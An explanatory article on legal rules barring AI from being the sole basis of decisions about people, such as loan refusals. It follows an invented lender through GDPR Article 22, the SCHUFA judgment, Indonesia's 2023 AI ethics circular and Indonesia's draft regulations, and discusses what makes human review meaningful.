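# Rules that AI must not be the sole basis of decisions about people, and how to make human review meaningful

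## What it means to forbid a decision made by AI alone

Under many laws and official guidelines, an AI system may not be the only basis for a decision that affects a person. Such a provision is a sole-determinant rule. In the usual example, someone applies for credit on a bank's website, software scores the application below a threshold, and a refusal arrives seconds later although nobody at the bank has looked at the file. The explanatory recitals of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), give "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of a solely automated decision.

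The applicant may lose a house over a mistake that no one noticed, and may find no one who can explain the decision. The bank gets fast, cheap and consistent decisions, but loses some of these advantages if a person has to read every file. A sole-determinant rule requires a person to be involved after the AI scores an application and before the bank refuses it. How much the rule achieves depends on what that person does.

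The running example is an invented lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its model approves 7,000 and refuses 3,000. Of those refusals, 300 are wrong, meaning that a competent loan officer with the full file and enough time would have granted the loan, but nobody at the lender knows which ones. If the lender sends out the model's decisions without review, each refusal is a solely automated decision, meaning one made with no human involvement that the law recognizes.

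Suppose the lender now hires staff to confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. If they click "confirm" 3,000 times without opening a file, they are rubber-stamping, which means approving AI outputs without real examination, and the 300 people wrongly refused still get the letter. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes, and the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Rubber-stamping scores zero on both, while a perfect reviewer at this lender would override 10% of refusals and catch 100% of the wrong ones. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer changed the right refusals. A reviewer who reversed 300 refusals at random would also have an override rate of 10%, but would on average correct only 30 of the wrong refusals and grant 270 loans that the lender had good reason to refuse.

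### From decision support to full automation

Many arrangements lie between a loan officer with a paper file and a fully automatic refusal. In decision support, a person makes the decision and the AI output is one input. The loan officer, for example, sees the score next to the payslips and the applicant's own account before deciding. Engineers have long ranked such arrangements on a scale of increasing machine authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the scale overlooks an important break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human does nothing, every suggested refusal goes out at level 6 and none does at level 5.

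Baum and Laux define two common terms by whether a decision can take effect without human action. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a process that runs by default and can step in. If all the reviewers fell ill for a day, a lender with humans in the loop would refuse nobody, while a lender with humans on the loop would send out its usual hundred or so refusals. A compulsory sign-off puts a human in the loop even if it has become pure routine, so the term describes the person's position in the process, not how well they do the job.

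Timing also matters for people on the loop. Only a supervisor who watches refusals as they come up can stop a wrong one before it reaches the applicant. A supervisor who reads last week's logs can still improve the lender's decisions, but only by changing how the model treats later applicants. A manager who sets limits in advance, for instance by barring automatic refusals of mortgages, can improve decisions too but may never see an individual case.

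The meaning of "human in the loop" is far from settled. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the term to anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people whom other writers would place "on the loop". A process is "off the loop" if nobody reviews or oversees it. They deliberately do not require the human to be effective, because the laws they survey often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do what lawmakers want of them. They also show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to move between floors, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a clerk who types in loan applications is involved in the lending process but not in judging whether the applicant is creditworthy.

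Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather not use "human in the loop" for decision systems. The metaphor comes from the engineering of remotely controlled machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A loan decision has no such return path. Their more practical complaint is that the phrase reassures people without disclosing what the human can see, when they can intervene, or whether the intervention has any effect. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Their objection to the metaphor seems a little literal, since Baum and Laux give the same words a precise meaning. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, and it applies to any rule that requires "a human in the loop" without saying more.

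Decision support can also turn into automation without any change to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and it affects experienced professionals as well as novices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS proposes a presumption that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation using the system (the deployer, in EU terms) should treat it as if it were running on its own and oversee it accordingly, though the EDPS does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision-maker.

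The rule's supporters usually hope for meaningful human review, which means review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. A reviewer can have three of these and lack the fourth. For example, an officer may have plenty of time but no permission to override the model, or may have permission but see only the score.

### Four reasons for the rule

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may want a human to play. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing a system down, have little to do with the person the decision affects. Four reasons to involve a human matter most for rules against decisions made by AI alone: correcting errors, respecting dignity, keeping someone accountable, and letting people contest the result. These reasons call for rather different reviewers.

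**Correcting errors.** A model can get the facts wrong, apply a sound general prediction to a person it does not fit, or reproduce a bias in its training data. At the lender, examples might be a misread payslip, an income that dipped during parental leave, and a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. With no human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. This suggests that review helped, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is still very bad. To correct errors, the reviewer must be able to recognise a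 wrong output and have the power to change it. The natural measure of success is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

**Respecting dignity.** On the strong version of this argument, letting a machine settle an important matter in someone's life treats that person as a bundle of data, even if the machine gets it right. All 3,000 refused applicants then have a complaint, including the 2,700 whom the lender was right to refuse. If the lender cut its wrong refusals from 300 to 3, most of the case for error correction would disappear, but the dignity argument would be just as strong. On this view, the applicant needs someone to consider their case, whether or not the outcome changes. Crootof and colleagues report that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has dismissed the strong version as "neo-Luddite". They find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters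 because of what they do for the applicant, such as hearing them out or taking account of unusual circumstances. That version is easier to defend, but it depends mostly on the other three reasons.

Naming a human decision-maker keeps someone accountable and makes it harder for an organisation to blame its software. Crootof and colleagues accept that this person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer is there to take the blame. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. A loan officer with 3,000 files a month and a manager who discourages overrides could easily become one. A rule that aims at accountability therefore has to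 cover the people who set the workload and chose the model, as well as the reviewer.

**Letting the person contest the result.** A refused applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal to decide whether to challenge it. Crootof and colleagues observe that a reviewer who only has to give reasons needs insight into how the model reached its result but could do without the power to change it. A reviewer who hears a challenge needs both. Unlike the other reasons for human review, contestation usually begins after the refusal and helps only those who come forward. If one in ten refused applicants asks for a review, and wrongly refused applicants ask no more often than the rest, even a flawless reviewer will correct only 30 of the lender's 300 errors.

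Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which role the human should play, because otherwise no one can design the job properly or tell whether it is working. Few of the rules in this field do this, partly because of their history.

### From the French law of 1978 to today's AI rules

The rule is several decades older than current AI. In data protection law, it goes back to France, where the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) became the law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved appraising human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of the same sort could use such processing, but not as the *seul fondement*, the sole basis. A bank, for example, could use a profile if it also relied on something else. Article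 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The stricter rule for courts survives as Article 47 of the same law. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government described it as the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice.

Few countries copied France at first. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, names only Portugal and Spain as having similar provisions before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. He also traces the European Commission's reasons, many of which resemble modern ones. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, and worried that institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also feared that human decision-makers would give too much weight to a computer's apparently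 objective result and abdicate their responsibilities, much like what is now called automation bias. In the Commission's lending example, a bank could grant loans on an automatic score, but after a negative score it had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. With that safeguard, the example lender would have to make 3,000 studies a month.

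Article 15 of the Directive gave everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data". The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states could implement this as a right for individuals to invoke, as Norway did in its own law, or as a prohibition, as Belgium did. The practical difference is considerable, because a right that people must invoke leaves the automated decision in place for anyone who does not object. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

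Bygrave also noted that, read strictly, "solely" would leave the rule covering nothing, since humans write the programs. He proposed a looser reading, under which a decision issued in a person's name is still solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. He nevertheless compared Article 15 to a house of cards, because the right depended on several conditions and fell if any one of them was not met.

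Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 and has its own tests for which decisions it covers. Newer rules address AI directly. Indonesia's communications ministry included a version of the idea in a 2023 circular on AI ethics, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The two EU laws are easy to confuse, but a lender could satisfy one and fail the other. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, but they read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene effectively.

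Officials have also become somewhat less enthusiastic about human review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) still treats oversight as an important safeguard, but warns against seeing it as a "silver bullet". The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem, and should not be used until its owners have dealt with the risks. It does not give a threshold for frequent intervention. If one in ten of a lender's automated refusals were wrong, for example, the lender would have reason to fix its model before hiring people to review the refusals.

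## What Indonesia's circular asks, and of whom

Indonesia's version of the rule is one clause in Circular No. 9 of 2023, a short ministerial document on AI ethics. Budi Arie Setiadi, then minister of communication and informatics, signed it on 19 December 2023. His ministry, now the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), announced it three days later. Two Indonesian law firms summarise the clause in English as a rule that AI must not be the "sole determinant" of certain decisions. The Indonesian wording that appeared in the press has no word for "sole", so the example lender could comply with one version while breaking the other.

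### Nine values and a clause on decisions

The technology magazine InfoKomputer printed the circular's provisions in Indonesian. Errors such as "expert sAstem" suggest that someone scanned the document itself rather than paraphrasing a press release. DataGuidance's *Indonesia*, a short notice on the announcement, points out that the ministry published the circular only in Indonesian. Every English version is therefore someone else's translation. Anyone drafting a contract or company policy around the clause should take the wording from the signed copy in the ministry's legal database.

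The circular defines AI broadly, as a form of programming on a computer device that carries out precise data processing or analysis, according to HBT's *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, one of the law firm summaries. HBT considers this wider than the definitions in the EU, Australia and Singapore. A simple scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments would probably count as AI.

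The nine values are inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property. Most are too general to settle a particular case, but a few matter to a lender. The accessibility value says that AI must not discriminate, which is relevant to a model that uses a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The credibility and accountability value requires that someone be able to answer for AI-produced information that reaches the public. The transparency value concerns the data that developers use, and says operators "can" (*dapat*) give entitled users access to information about that data. It does not give refused applicants a right to the reasons for the refusal.

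The circular lists six points on implementation after the values. One describes AI-based programming as a support for human activity. Another gives the government, operators and users the job of supervising AI to prevent misuse and illegal uses, but this does not include checking individual decisions.

The clause on decisions is the second of seven responsibilities, which also include protecting the public's data, preventing racism and managing risks. It requires the organisation to ensure that AI does not serve as "penentu kebijakan dan/atau pengambil keputusan yang menyangkut kemanusiaan" (literally, "a determiner of policy and/or a maker of decisions that concern humanity"). Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role a human should play in an automated process, but this clause doesn't mention a human. The circular also has no provisions on who should review a decision, what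 they should see or how someone could appeal.

### Whom the circular addresses

The ministry's draft, described in Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covered only businesses with the industry code for AI-based programming, KBLI 62015. The final version also covers public and private electronic system operators, which are the public bodies and private organisations that run websites, apps and similar systems.

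Lawyers disagree about which operators the circular covers. The other law firm summary, AHP's *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence*, lists all public and private operators as addressees, alongside the programming businesses. HBT includes only operators that do AI-based programming. The minister's statement, in ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI*, puts businesses, AI-based programming and operators in a single phrase, which fits HBT's reading more easily. AHP also ties the circular's main requirement, internal guidelines on AI ethics, to organisations that do AI programming.

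Some evidence supports the wider reading, though. HBT reports that the circular's definition of implementing AI includes marketing and use as well as research and development. While the circular was still a draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, described it as intended for organisations and companies that use AI, particularly those with the programming code.

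Whether the circular covers the lender may depend on where the lender got its model. If its own data scientists built the software, the circular covers it on either reading. If it bought the software, the circular covers the vendor, while the lender is on AHP's list of addressees but perhaps not on HBT's. That would be an odd result for the clause on decisions, because the vendor never meets an applicant and has little control over whether a loan officer reads the file, whereas the lender controls staffing and the refusal letters. The clause makes more sense if it covers organisations that use AI, even though the minister's statement suggests that it doesn't.

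The minister said the circular also covers foreign platforms that operate in Indonesia, according to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*. *Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026) reports that the government plans to use AI to determine which low-income households are eligible for cash transfers. Public operators therefore matter too, since wrongly refusing a household this money could do more harm than most loan refusals.

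### AI may not decide, or may not decide alone

The two law firms' English summaries use the phrase "sole determinant", but the English versions that follow the ministry's announcement do not include "sole". *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (Susanto, 2023) has the rule that AI must not be "a policy determinant and/or decision maker that involves humanity", and DataGuidance uses nearly the same words. The law firms' summaries also merge the two Indonesian nouns, one for a determiner of policy and one for a taker of decisions, into a single determinant of both.

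Indonesian has ordinary words for "sole" and "only". Article 10 of the Personal Data Protection Law, enacted a year before the circular, uses *hanya* ("only") for decisions based only on automated processing, and the ministry could have copied it. Neither firm explains why it added the word in translation. They may have had European data protection law in mind, or thought that a literal translation would sound like a ban on any use of AI in decisions.

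Read literally, the clause allows AI to inform a decision but requires a person to make it, while the law firms read it as allowing AI to make the decision as long as something else contributes. The difference is clearest in four ways the lender might handle refusals, assuming the clause covers its loans.

| How the lender refuses a loan | AI may not decide | AI may not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
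| The model scores the application and the letter goes out | Breach | Breach |
| The software refuses if the score is low and income is below a fixed minimum, and nobody looks | Probably a breach | Arguably allowed |
| Staff click "confirm" without opening the file | Breach in substance | Allowed on paper |
| A loan officer reads the file, with the score beside it, and decides | Allowed | Allowed |

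The fixed income threshold in the table is a second basis for the decision, so the lender could argue that the AI was not the "sole" determinant even though no person took part. The French law of 1978 had a similar gap. Under the literal reading, the lender would have to argue that the score did not decide the case, which is hard if nearly everyone who fails the income test also has a low score.

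Other parts of the circular mostly favour the literal reading. If AI supports human activity, the activity, here deciding on a loan, still belongs to a person. Susanto reports that the minister presented this supporting role as one of the three main ways to put the ethical values into practice. The draft that Mondaq summarised also favours the literal reading, because the equivalent responsibility there was to ensure that AI "does not replace human existence". Though oddly worded, this suggests that the drafters were worried about AI taking over from people, which has largely happened when a person only adds a click.

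The circular's value of credibility and accountability partly supports the law firms' reading. It refers to making decisions from the information that AI produces, so the ministry clearly expected AI outputs to inform decisions. This rules out the most extreme interpretation, under which a loan officer could not look at a score, but it does not show that AI may decide as long as it does not do so alone. HBT also notes that Indonesia's financial regulator accepts that AI can speed up financial transactions, and much of that speed would be lost if a person had to decide every case. This is a practical and perhaps good reason to prefer a softer rule, but it is not evidence of what the clause means.

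The literal reading, that AI may support the decision but a person has to make it, is therefore the better one. Organisations that rely on the English summaries risk falling short of the circular's standard.

Both readings cover approvals as well as refusals, because a solely automated approval is also a decision by AI. A lender that followed the clause literally would therefore need people to decide all 10,000 applications a month, including the 7,000 that the model would approve. At ten minutes a file, that would take about 1,670 hours, or between ten and eleven full-time staff. Reviewing only the refusals would take 500 hours, or about three staff. The lender could reasonably argue that the clause aims to protect people and that nobody needs protection from a loan they asked for, though an applicant who cannot repay the loan might need it.

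### Which decisions concern "humanity"

*Kemanusiaan* comes from the word for a human being and can mean humankind, humane conduct or humanitarian concern. It also appears in the second principle of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, and HBT translates that principle as "just and civilised humanity". The word has moral weight in Indonesian but gives little practical guidance on, for example, sorting loan applications.

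If the phrase meant only the fate of humankind, the clause would cover almost nothing that a programming business or a website operator does. AHP's "human livelihood" is far more practical and would cover many loan decisions, but it is as much an interpretation as a translation. The best clue is that the circular also uses *kemanusiaan* as the name of one of its nine values, and the text under that value mentions human rights, social relations, people's beliefs, and their opinions or thoughts. If the word means the same in both places, the clause covers decisions that seriously affect a person's rights or place in society, including some that have nothing to do with income.

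Refusing a mortgage or a loan that keeps a small business open would probably count, since either can determine where a family lives or how it earns a living, while refusing to raise a credit card limit probably would not. The circular gives no guidance on the many personal loans between these cases, as it has no minimum amount, no list of sectors and no test of how serious the effect must be. A cautious lender would write its own list of which refusals count and record the reasons, because two honest compliance officers could otherwise classify the same loan differently.

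The clause covers policies as well as decisions. Suppose the lender's officers read every file, but the software resets the approval threshold each month and no manager checks it. People make the individual decisions, but AI arguably determines the policy that most of those decisions follow. On either reading, a person should set or at least approve the threshold.

### Why the circular does not bind, and what does

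In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, Nandini answers a student's questions for the ministry's legal bureau and explains that circulars contain no sanctions and have no place in the hierarchy of legislation under Law No. 12 of 2011. The ministry chose a circular because it was quick and flexible, and could fill a legal gap while officials prepared binding rules.

AHP agrees about the hierarchy but infers that a circular still binds the parties it addresses. However, in remarks quoted by InfoKomputer, the minister who issued this circular called it a guideline that is not legally binding. Some reports, including one from the news agency ANTARA, said that violators could face penalties. But according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*, the ministry would deal with violations under existing laws, including those on electronic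 transactions and personal data. A lender that ignored the clause on decisions would therefore face a penalty only if it also broke one of those laws.

There may be a way around this. AHP reports that a senior ministry official pointed to Article 40A of the electronic transactions law, which lets the government order operators to adjust their systems or take other specific action in the interest of a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. Operators must comply, and in theory the ministry could order the lender to include a person in its refusal process. But the article allows many kinds of orders, so the official's remark is weak evidence that the ministry would use it this way.

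*Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* (The Jakarta Post, 2023) reports that some analysts wanted the government to concentrate on binding legislation, such as a cybersecurity bill, while other experts defended the circular as a crucial step towards binding rules. A circular can help a company that wants to behave well and needs something to show its board, but it does little for an applicant whose lender has no interest in following it.

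That applicant has a better claim under Article 10 of the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. People may object to a decision based only on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. Unlike the circular, Article 10 is binding, but applicants who are wrongly refused have to invoke it themselves. The word "only" also gives the lender an incentive to have staff click "confirm" and then argue that the decision was no longer fully automated.

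Enforcement is also a problem. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*, the supervisory authority for data protection still depended on a draft presidential regulation in 2026. Applicants have therefore had the right for some years without the specialist regulator that should help them use it.

Some AI developers are also required by law to adopt an ethics policy. According to the law firm MoFo, Ministerial Regulation No. 15 of 2025, in force since 22 October 2025, binds companies with the business code for AI-based programming. They must have internal policies on data and AI ethics, meet competence standards, tell the public about their innovations, and report to the ministry each year on how they manage, secure and govern data. A 2021 regulation already required the ethics policy, and the minister hoped businesses would use the circular to write it. The circular can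 therefore influence a policy that the law requires, although on MoFo's account businesses do not have to include the circular's clause on decisions. Indonesia has since given AI-based programming a new code, 62194, but has not amended the regulation to match.

A lender that buys its software would usually fall outside that code. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) says that Indonesia has no specific laws on the use of AI and that companies generally handle it internally. The one recent exception in MoFo's list is a trade ministry regulation on online commerce. Since June 2026, it has required sellers to tell consumers when AI recommends or promotes goods and services, and platforms to provide a way to complain about AI-generated information or correct it. The regulation might cover a marketplace that promotes loans, but it doesn't give applicants a right to have a person decide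 their application.

### What the financial regulator expects of lenders

In December 2023, the Financial Services Authority (OJK) and four industry associations issued more specific guidance, an AI ethics guide for financial technology firms. English summaries of this guide also conflict. AHP reports that it calls for a "human in the loop", while HBT reports a "human-on-the-loop" approach. For an online lender, the difference is whether a person must approve each refusal before it goes out, or refusals go out unless a person intervenes.

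HBT also says the purpose is for firms to have the knowledge and ability to control their AI processes and explain them to consumers. That purpose fits a supervisor better than a person who signs every refusal, so HBT's version seems more likely. Either way, the guide is a basis for codes of conduct rather than a regulation. A fintech lender could follow it with supervisors on the loop and still fall short of the ministry's circular, which, read literally, calls for a person to decide.

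Banks have had their own guidance since April 2025, covering human oversight, accountability, model and data risks, and cybersecurity. MoFo classes it as a recommendation, not a law, but reports that OJK calls it a minimum benchmark for the sector. A bank would be unwise to treat the guidance as optional, because OJK supervises banks and can ask why one fell below the benchmark.

### The draft presidential regulation

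The government has for some time been drafting two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, though officials sometimes refer to them as a single regulation. These would be stronger than the circular because a presidential regulation, unlike a circular, has a place in the hierarchy of legislation.

*Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (Putri, 2026) is the fullest English account of the ethics draft, and covers the text of 27 January 2026. The draft has three levels of risk. Unacceptable uses threaten people's safety and human rights. Examples include social scoring that determines access to services, and real-time face recognition that tracks the public without a legal basis. High-risk uses include those that involve specific personal data, such as health or financial records, and those that may significantly affect areas such as employment, education,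 law enforcement or access to finance. Low-risk uses, such as most product recommendations in online shops or a chatbot that gives out office hours, pose little or no threat.

The lender's model is high-risk on both grounds, because it processes personal financial data and affects access to finance. These grounds are much clearer than the question of whether a loan concerns humanity. The cash transfer system would almost certainly be high-risk too, since it affects an essential public service.

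It is less clear what the lender would then have to do. Putri describes self-assessments that may cover bias, privacy and accountability for decisions, along with incident reports, regular reports by sector and a monitoring system that the government has yet to specify. Ministries and businesses in each sector would have two years to prepare. The draft has no full licensing or sanctions regime, so it could be legally binding and still carry little penalty for the lender. Noer and Putra defend this light approach by arguing that Indonesian regulators are still building their capacity and might be unable to enforce strict rules. Their concern is fair, but a self-assessment by the lender is unlikely to find the 300 wrong refusals unless someone goes back and reads a sample of the files.

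Official statements on human oversight go further than Putri's account of the text. She recommends oversight as one of several measures for businesses with high-risk systems, but does not quote an article that requires it. According to *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026), deputy minister Nezar Patria said in August 2026 that the regulation would require AI to augment human judgment rather than replace it, particularly in high-impact decisions. He also said that systems affecting the public would be expected to have meaningful human oversight. Officials may have strengthened the text after January, or Patria may have been describing its general aim. His wording is closer to the literal reading of the circular than to the law firms' "sole determinant".

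The clause on decisions may not be kept in its present form. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing about an earlier draft of the regulation, explain that it should strengthen and formalise the circular's ethical values. The clause is one of the circular's responsibilities, not one of its nine values, so a law based on those values would not automatically include it.

In October 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) reported that the government had missed its first target for the AI rules and now expected to launch them in early 2026. By June 2026, the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, according to *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026). On 27 July the ministry announced that drafting was complete, but Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* (2026) still classed the regulation as under deliberation.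 These accounts are consistent, because MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reported that week that the ministries had finished their review and the draft was waiting for the president's approval.

Debate continued in the autumn. In September, The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and administrative decrees were not enough for such a consequential technology. Civil society groups, which had already commented on the ethics draft, made proposals on incident reporting in EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026). In mid-November, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing regulation in response to attacks by AI agents, which may be a separate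 measure. None of this amounts to a signed regulation, so a lender should treat the January text as a guide to the government's intentions.

Noer and Putra expected both regulations by the end of 2026 if the ministries avoided further delays. Nezar has said that a comprehensive AI law will follow. In December 2023, Budi Arie had also called the circular a bridge to such a law.

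## Deciding whether GDPR Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR is a binding sole-determinant rule for lenders in the EU. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for applying it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. All three conditions must be met. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using someone's personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or economic situation.

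If any condition fails, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. If all three hold, the organisation can make the decision only if one of three exceptions applies.

### Decision, automation and effect

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly because a recital says that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that even calculating a credit score can count. The example lender's refusals are clearly decisions. A higher interest rate or a lower credit limit is probably one too, but it would still have to pass the other two tests.

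The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Taken literally, this would mean that Article 22 no longer covered a refusal once a member of staff had clicked "confirm". However, FPF (2022), a review of the case law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that solely automated processing can sometimes include human involvement. That makes sense when staff only type in applications or post the letters, since they do not assess anyone. It is less clear when staff glance at a file and confirm the result, and regulators have their own tests for whether such a review is meaningful.

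Article 22 covers automated processing whether or not it uses AI, so even a spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants would count. A lender therefore cannot avoid the article by adding a fixed minimum income requirement to an AI score, as it arguably could under the law firms' version of Indonesia's circular.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or obligations, for example by ending a benefit payment. A refused loan doesn't change the applicant's legal position, so Article 22 normally covers it only if its effect is "similarly significant". The recitals give online credit refusals and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. For less obvious cases, FPF found that the case law requires examining several factors each time.

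An Austrian case suggests that Article 22 has no high financial threshold. According to a CJEU press release, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer information about its automated decision-making. However, the question that later reached the CJEU was about the explanation owed to the customer, not whether losing the contract was significant.

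Approvals can have legal effects too, because they lead to a contract under which the applicant owes money. On this reading, the lender needs an exception for its 7,000 automated approvals as well as its 3,000 refusals.

### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this bans the decisions or only lets people object to them. The 1995 Directive had left that choice to member states. If it is a ban, the lender must qualify for an exception before it sends the first letter.

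The word "right" favours the weaker reading, but the exceptions suggest that Article 22 is a ban. One exception is the person's explicit consent, which would be odd to require if the lender could already go ahead whenever the person said nothing.

The CJEU settled the matter in the SCHUFA case by holding that Article 22 contains "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Bristows, reports this holding alongside the better-known ruling on credit scores. The prohibition may be just as important for applicants, because most of the 300 people whom the lender wrongly refuses do not know that they have anything to object to.

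The ban has exceptions, though. If the lender can rely on one, it may refuse applications automatically, and applicants who want a person to look at their case usually have to ask.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. A lender must decide whether to grant a loan before making it, but software does not necessarily have to make that decision. The example lender would need only about three staff to review its refusals, so it would struggle to show that full automation is necessary. A shop that offers credit at the checkout has a better argument because customers will not wait an hour for an answer, although the shop created the need for speed by offering instant credit.

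EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions. The recitals give monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, and the Court held in SCHUFA that these include appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. National lawmakers cannot use this exception to bypass the GDPR's general principles, and they cannot fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against an individual's.

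The remaining exception is explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an applicant who must consent or go without the loan has little freedom to refuse. A lender relying on consent would be safer if it offered a decision by a loan officer, on the same terms, to anyone who refused consent.

A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must itself give applicants the right to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to contest the result. When it collects their data, it must also tell them about the automated decision-making, the logic involved and the likely consequences, in a meaningful way. Applicants can ask for this information again later. Under the recitals, such decisions should not concern children, but the article itself contains no such rule.

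The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes data on health, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and trade union membership, and data that reveals ethnic origin. An automated decision can use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. These rules could easily apply to a lender whose model reads bank statements, since the statements may show union dues, donations to a church or payments to a clinic. The exception for contracts would not be enough, so the lender would have to remove those entries or obtain explicit consent to use them. A postcode that stands in for ethnicity might also count as sensitive data.

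### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA sells German lenders and other businesses information about people's creditworthiness. To calculate a score, it assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as that group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong.

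SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal. SCHUFA had the information but said it had not made a decision, and the lender that made the decision generally would not have the information. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be the automated decision.

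The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The first two conditions were easily met, because the Court read "decision" broadly and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly, even though the agency doesn't refuse the loan itself.

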